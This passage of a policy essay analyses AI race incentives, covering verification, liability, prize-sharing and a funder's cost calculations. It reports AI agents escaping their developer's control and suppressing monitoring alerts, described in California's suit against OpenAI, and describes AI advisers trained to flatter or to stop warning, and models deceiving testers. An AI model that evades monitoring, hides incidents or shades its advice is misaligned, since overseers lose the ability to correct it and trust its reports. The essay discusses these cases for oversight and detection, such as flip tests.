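The more dangerous a leader thinks the race is, the less assurance she needs that her rival will hold back. In the running example, if the company head puts the danger at 20%, she should hold back if she thinks there is at least a 44% chance that her rival will too. At 12%, just above her threshold belief, she needs to be 81% sure. Below 10%, no assurance is enough. Once a leader is in a stag hunt, a funder could therefore work on either providing further evidence of danger or building trust between the rivals.

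A conditional commitment further reduces an AI leader's risk of the worst outcome, which is holding back while her rival races. She promises to stop only when inspectors confirm that her rival has stopped. If the rival refuses, she races as she would have done anyway. The promise is safe only if the inspectors are reliable and can spot a breach quickly. Publishing their findings to both companies at once also makes the findings common knowledge, so each company knows that the other has seen them.

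Companies may refuse inspection because it would expose their secrets. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes AI intermediaries that could examine confidential records without being able to pass them on. Such a system might read two companies' computing logs and report only whether either had started a large training run, so neither would learn how capable the other's models were. But the system would have to be very hard to hack or bribe, and Forethought says of its related proposal for AI negotiators that the security needed for high stakes does not exist yet. Forethought also warns that AI companies could use confidential coordination to collude against everyone else. They could secretly agree on prices, for example, so a regulator should see the terms of their agreements.

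### Liability and shared prizes

A leader who gains by racing regardless needs different payoffs, and Tan calculates how much they would have to change. In the earlier example from his model, where each player loses 9 in a catastrophe, a company deploys for any prize above 0.25, although the prize justifies the risk to the company itself only above 2.5. When the rival's loss is also counted, that threshold rises to 4.75, which Tan treats as the social optimum.

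He considers two remedies. A private liability falls only on the company that deploys, so it does not cancel out. Prize-sharing gives the loser part of the winner's gains, for example through a "windfall clause" that obliges the winner to distribute them. Putting the example's numbers into his formulas gives these results:

| Measure | Prize above which a company deploys |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25 |
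| Liability of 9 | 2.50 |
| Liability of 18 | 4.75 |
| Loser receives 25% of the prize | 0.50 |
| Loser receives just over 47% of the prize | 4.75 |
| Liability of 9, and loser receives 25% | 5.00 |

The liability has to be twice the catastrophe's cost to each player, because there are two players. Half that liability has about half the effect. Partial prize-sharing is less effective, since giving the loser a quarter of the prize achieves very little and the full effect requires an almost equal split. However, half the full liability combined with a quarter share is enough.

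Tan wants companies to deposit the money before they deploy, since nobody could collect it after an extinction. A company would lose its deposit if it deployed without a certificate from independent safety assessors, whether or not anything went wrong. His formula is milder, because the company pays only if its AI turns out to be misaligned. If the loss is certain, a deposit of 3.6 has the same effect as a liability of 18. Even 3.6 is two-fifths of each player's loss in a global catastrophe, and no company could raise it. Tan accepts that the full deposit is impossible in practice, but thinks a smaller one would still deter companies somewhat.

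A company that expects to dominate the world may be willing to lose any deposit, so Tan also wants prize-sharing. But prize-sharing has the commitment problem that Fearon described, because a winner that powerful might break its promise to share and keep everything. A compulsory waiting period, such as the one Amodei proposes, avoids this problem because it applies before anyone has won. All of these measures also need reliable information. For example, nobody would know when to take the deposit without assessors who can tell a safe system from an unsafe one.

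### California's suit against OpenAI

California is trying to impose liability through the courts. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. No court has yet tested the allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

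The complaint describes problems with both incentives and information. If OpenAI put growth first, it had the wrong incentives. But OpenAI also says it didn't learn that it had lost control of its agents until Hugging Face told it days later, so it lacked information as well. An order to improve monitoring would address the lack of information, and a large enough penalty would address the incentives.

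The penalty may be small or large, depending on how the court counts violations. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation, as well as restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. The complaint says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If the court counted 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size, but if it counted one for each of a million misled customers, they would total $5 billion. Any profits OpenAI had to surrender and any changes the court ordered could matter more than either figure.

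In Tan's terms, the suit has the advantage of imposing a cost on OpenAI and not on its rivals, but that cost comes after the harm, and only if California wins. The suit could also discourage openness. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosure that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company that expects its safety research to be used against it in court may publish less of it. Lawmakers could reduce this temptation by punishing concealment more heavily than promptly reported incidents.

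When the company pays a penalty, the person who made the decision may not feel it. The Florida Attorney General tries to address this in a separate suit by seeking to hold Sam Altman personally liable for harm to people in Florida.

### Evidence that works through other people

California's complaint also quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI employees about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". OpenAI's chief executive almost certainly knew about this concern already, but the warning gave a prosecutor an argument. Public evidence can therefore loosen an incentive constraint even if the leader learns nothing from it, because it changes how other people act toward her.

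Insurers are a simple example. To use invented figures, suppose a company buys $1 billion of cover against damage by its AI agents, and a public report raises the insurer's estimate of the chance of a full claim from 1% to 5% a year. The fair premium rises from $10 million to $50 million. The company may have known the true risk all along, but now it has to pay for it. Similarly, investors can demand a lower share price, voters can punish an official who ignored a published warning, and staff can refuse to work on a project once they know that their colleagues object too.

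Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), on how societies work out what to believe, proposes a tool called "reliability tracking". It would collect a public figure's past statements, sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises, and score each against what happened. Forethought suggests selling assessments of companies' statements to financial firms that trade on them. A chief executive who expected investors to see her record would have a reason to make more accurate predictions and keep more of her promises. She might also say only vague or boring things, delete old statements or sue. No one would be left to score a correct forecast of human extinction, so the tracker would have to judge leaders on smaller matters, such as whether they predicted their own models' security failures.

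Other people's reactions to public evidence can also strengthen the wrong incentives. A report that a model can do dangerous things also shows that the model is powerful, so investors may pay more for the company's shares after reading it. Before relying on public evidence, a funder should ask who will read it, what power they have over the leader and what they want from her.

### Whether leaders will use the tools

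A tool can fail because nobody with power uses it. *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, a talk by the head of Elicit, which makes AI research tools, suggests that helping with adoption may be the most important task in the field. Forethought's work on strategic awareness points out that a tool that would benefit an organisation may still need someone inside it to risk their reputation by introducing it. As the American cities showed, a tool also needs a place in an existing routine.

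Supporters reply that a few users may be enough. *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*, a short note that deliberately argues only the favourable side, says that tools for reflection could be extremely consequential if "a handful of key decision-makers" adopted them, and that other tools could work if only journalists, academics or lawyers did. The argument about journalists and lawyers is more convincing, because they already want to know what companies are hiding and can change a leader's incentives without her cooperation. Forethought expects the key decision-makers to be the hardest to persuade, but they are few enough for a funder to approach individually, and an adviser whom the company head already trusts could use the tool for her.

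### AI advisers that stop warning

An AI company's leaders will probably take advice from AI systems their own company trained, and the company has a reason to train away any tendency to warn against building more powerful AI. Training can do this without anyone intending it if staff give low ratings to answers that recommend delay, just as users' ratings made GPT-4o flatter people.

Suppose a fifth of the company head's planned training runs are dangerous. An honest adviser warns about 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones, so when it raises no objection, she can reasonably put the danger at about 5%. After biased training, it warns about only 10% of the dangerous runs and 2% of the safe ones. Its silence now means a danger of about 19%, but if she doesn't know about the training, she still reads it as 5%. With a threshold of 10%, she goes ahead when she should not. She would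 have been safer with no adviser at all, because she would then have assumed 20%. (These numbers are invented too.)

Outsiders can test whether an AI adviser favours the company that built it. Forethought proposes "flip tests", which give an AI the same scenario twice and swap the organisations' names. An evaluator could describe one training run as Anthropic's and then as OpenAI's, and see whether Claude judges the risk differently. Elicit argues that publishing such results would give companies a reason to remove the bias. But an adviser that played down the danger of every company's AI would pass a flip test. To detect this, evaluators would have to compare its past warnings with the incidents that followed. A leader could also consult an adviser built by a competitor, though the competitor might want her to delay.

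Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that anyone with enough computing power will be able to build tools like these quickly, so the difficulty will be getting people to trust the right ones. It suggests that organisations with good incentives but little money could publish evaluations of other people's tools, which may cost less than building their own. For a small funder worried about corrupted advice, funding these evaluations looks like a better use of money than funding another forecasting model.

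### Helping a leader race better

People can use good analysis to pursue whatever goal they have, and a company head may respond to news of a rival's progress by cutting safety tests short. Forethought calls its forecasting and intelligence tools "double-edged swords", and worries that they could help people scheme at others' expense or let the richest users pull further ahead. Its best guess is that developing them is still good overall, especially if many people have access, but it describes this as a judgement call.

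Wide access would prevent any one company from monopolizing foresight. But in the models of Armstrong and of Emery-Xu and their colleagues, telling close rivals how close they are can make both less careful. A funder can lower this risk by choosing which questions a tool answers. The tool can fairly safely give everyone evidence about why models deceive their testers, but not a live ranking of who is ahead.

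Giving a leader better information is most dangerous when she is in a prisoner's dilemma. Forethought's decision-support essay grants that people can fully endorse choices that are bad for the world, and racing is such a choice for her. A clearer briefing may only remove the doubts that were slowing her down.

### A small funder's calculation

Suppose a funder has $300,000 and is considering a forecasting tool for the company head's decision. All the numbers below are invented, and each probability assumes that the steps before it have succeeded:

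- There is a 30% chance that she or a trusted adviser uses the tool in time.
- There is a 40% chance that it fills a real gap in her knowledge.
- There is a 25% chance that what she learns carries her across her threshold belief.
- There is a 50% chance that she has the authority to act on it.

Multiplying these gives 1.5%, or one changed decision for every $20 million spent on similar grants. That could still be well worth the money if the decision affects millions of lives. But the 25% is an average over very different situations. The next table shows how the estimate would change under each of three diagnoses, assuming they are equally likely.

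| Diagnosis | Chance of crossing the threshold | Chance of changing the decision | Cost per changed decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 25% | 1.5% | $20 million |
| She lacks facts | 65% | 3.9% | $7.7 million |
| She holds a motivated belief | 9% | 0.54% | $56 million |
| She gains by racing regardless | 1% | 0.06% | $500 million |

The diagnosis changes the chance of crossing the threshold far more than the funder could change the other factors. Doubling the chance that she uses the tool would only double each result, so promoting it would be nearly worthless if she gains by racing regardless. The diagnosis could also show that her board would certainly overrule her. The last factor, and therefore the product, would then be zero, and the tool should go to the board instead.

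We can use the same numbers to estimate what a diagnosis is worth. Suppose the funder could instead support work on verification and liability, which has a 2% chance of changing the decision whatever the diagnosis. Without a diagnosis, that work is the better grant. A reliable diagnosis would let the funder choose the forecasting tool if the company head lacked facts and the verification and liability work if she didn't, raising the average chance to about 2.6%. If the chance of success is proportional to spending, the diagnosis is worth up to about $72,000, almost a quarter of the budget.

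The calculation leaves out two things that could lower the tool's estimated value. Someone else might build it anyway, which is likely for forecasting because Forethought thinks investors are already interested. The tool might also change the decision for the worse. A 1% chance that it persuades a cautious leader to hurry would cancel most of the 1.5%.

### Recording the decision beforehand

To learn whether a remedy worked, a funder has to know what the leader would have done without it. The record of risk estimates suggested earlier as a test for motivated belief could show this if, before seeing the analysis, the company head also wrote down what she intends to do, the probability of catastrophe at which she would choose differently, and what she expects her rival to do.

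Suppose an AI leader writes down that she will start a training run on Monday, that she estimates the danger at 5%, and that she would wait if her estimate reached 10%. If a briefing raises her estimate to 12% and she waits, she was probably constrained by a lack of information. If she starts anyway, either she misjudged her own threshold or something else, such as her board, is constraining her. Other remedies should change other parts of this record. Liability should lower the level of danger at which she would wait, even if her estimate stays at 5%. Verification should change what she expects her rival to do.

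Her use and praise of the briefings are much weaker evidence that they work. She may read every briefing because they help her talk to investors, and praise the ones that agree with her. Forethought suggests judging decision-support tools by what users think on reflection rather than by their immediate reactions. This is an improvement, but people can still be satisfied, on reflection, with a decision that the tool didn't change.

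Leaders also change their minds for unrelated reasons, so a funder who works with many teams could give the analysis to a random half of them. Suppose each half makes 20 decisions, and four change with the analysis and one without it. If the analysis had no effect, chance alone would still put at least four of the five changes in the half that received it about one time in six. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real increase from 5% to 20% in the share of decisions that change, the funder would need about 75 decisions in each half. AI companies make far fewer large decisions than that. For those, the funder has to check whether the plan changed after the leader received the analysis but before an incident, a new law or a rival's announcement gave the leader another reason to change it.

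A leader should start the run if good evidence shows that the danger is below her threshold, so going ahead doesn't always mean the tool failed. The record should therefore also list, before anyone knows the results, which findings would change her choice. If none of those findings appear over many decisions, the tool addresses the wrong questions. If they do appear and she keeps to her original plan, the funder should stop improving the tool and diagnose the decision again.
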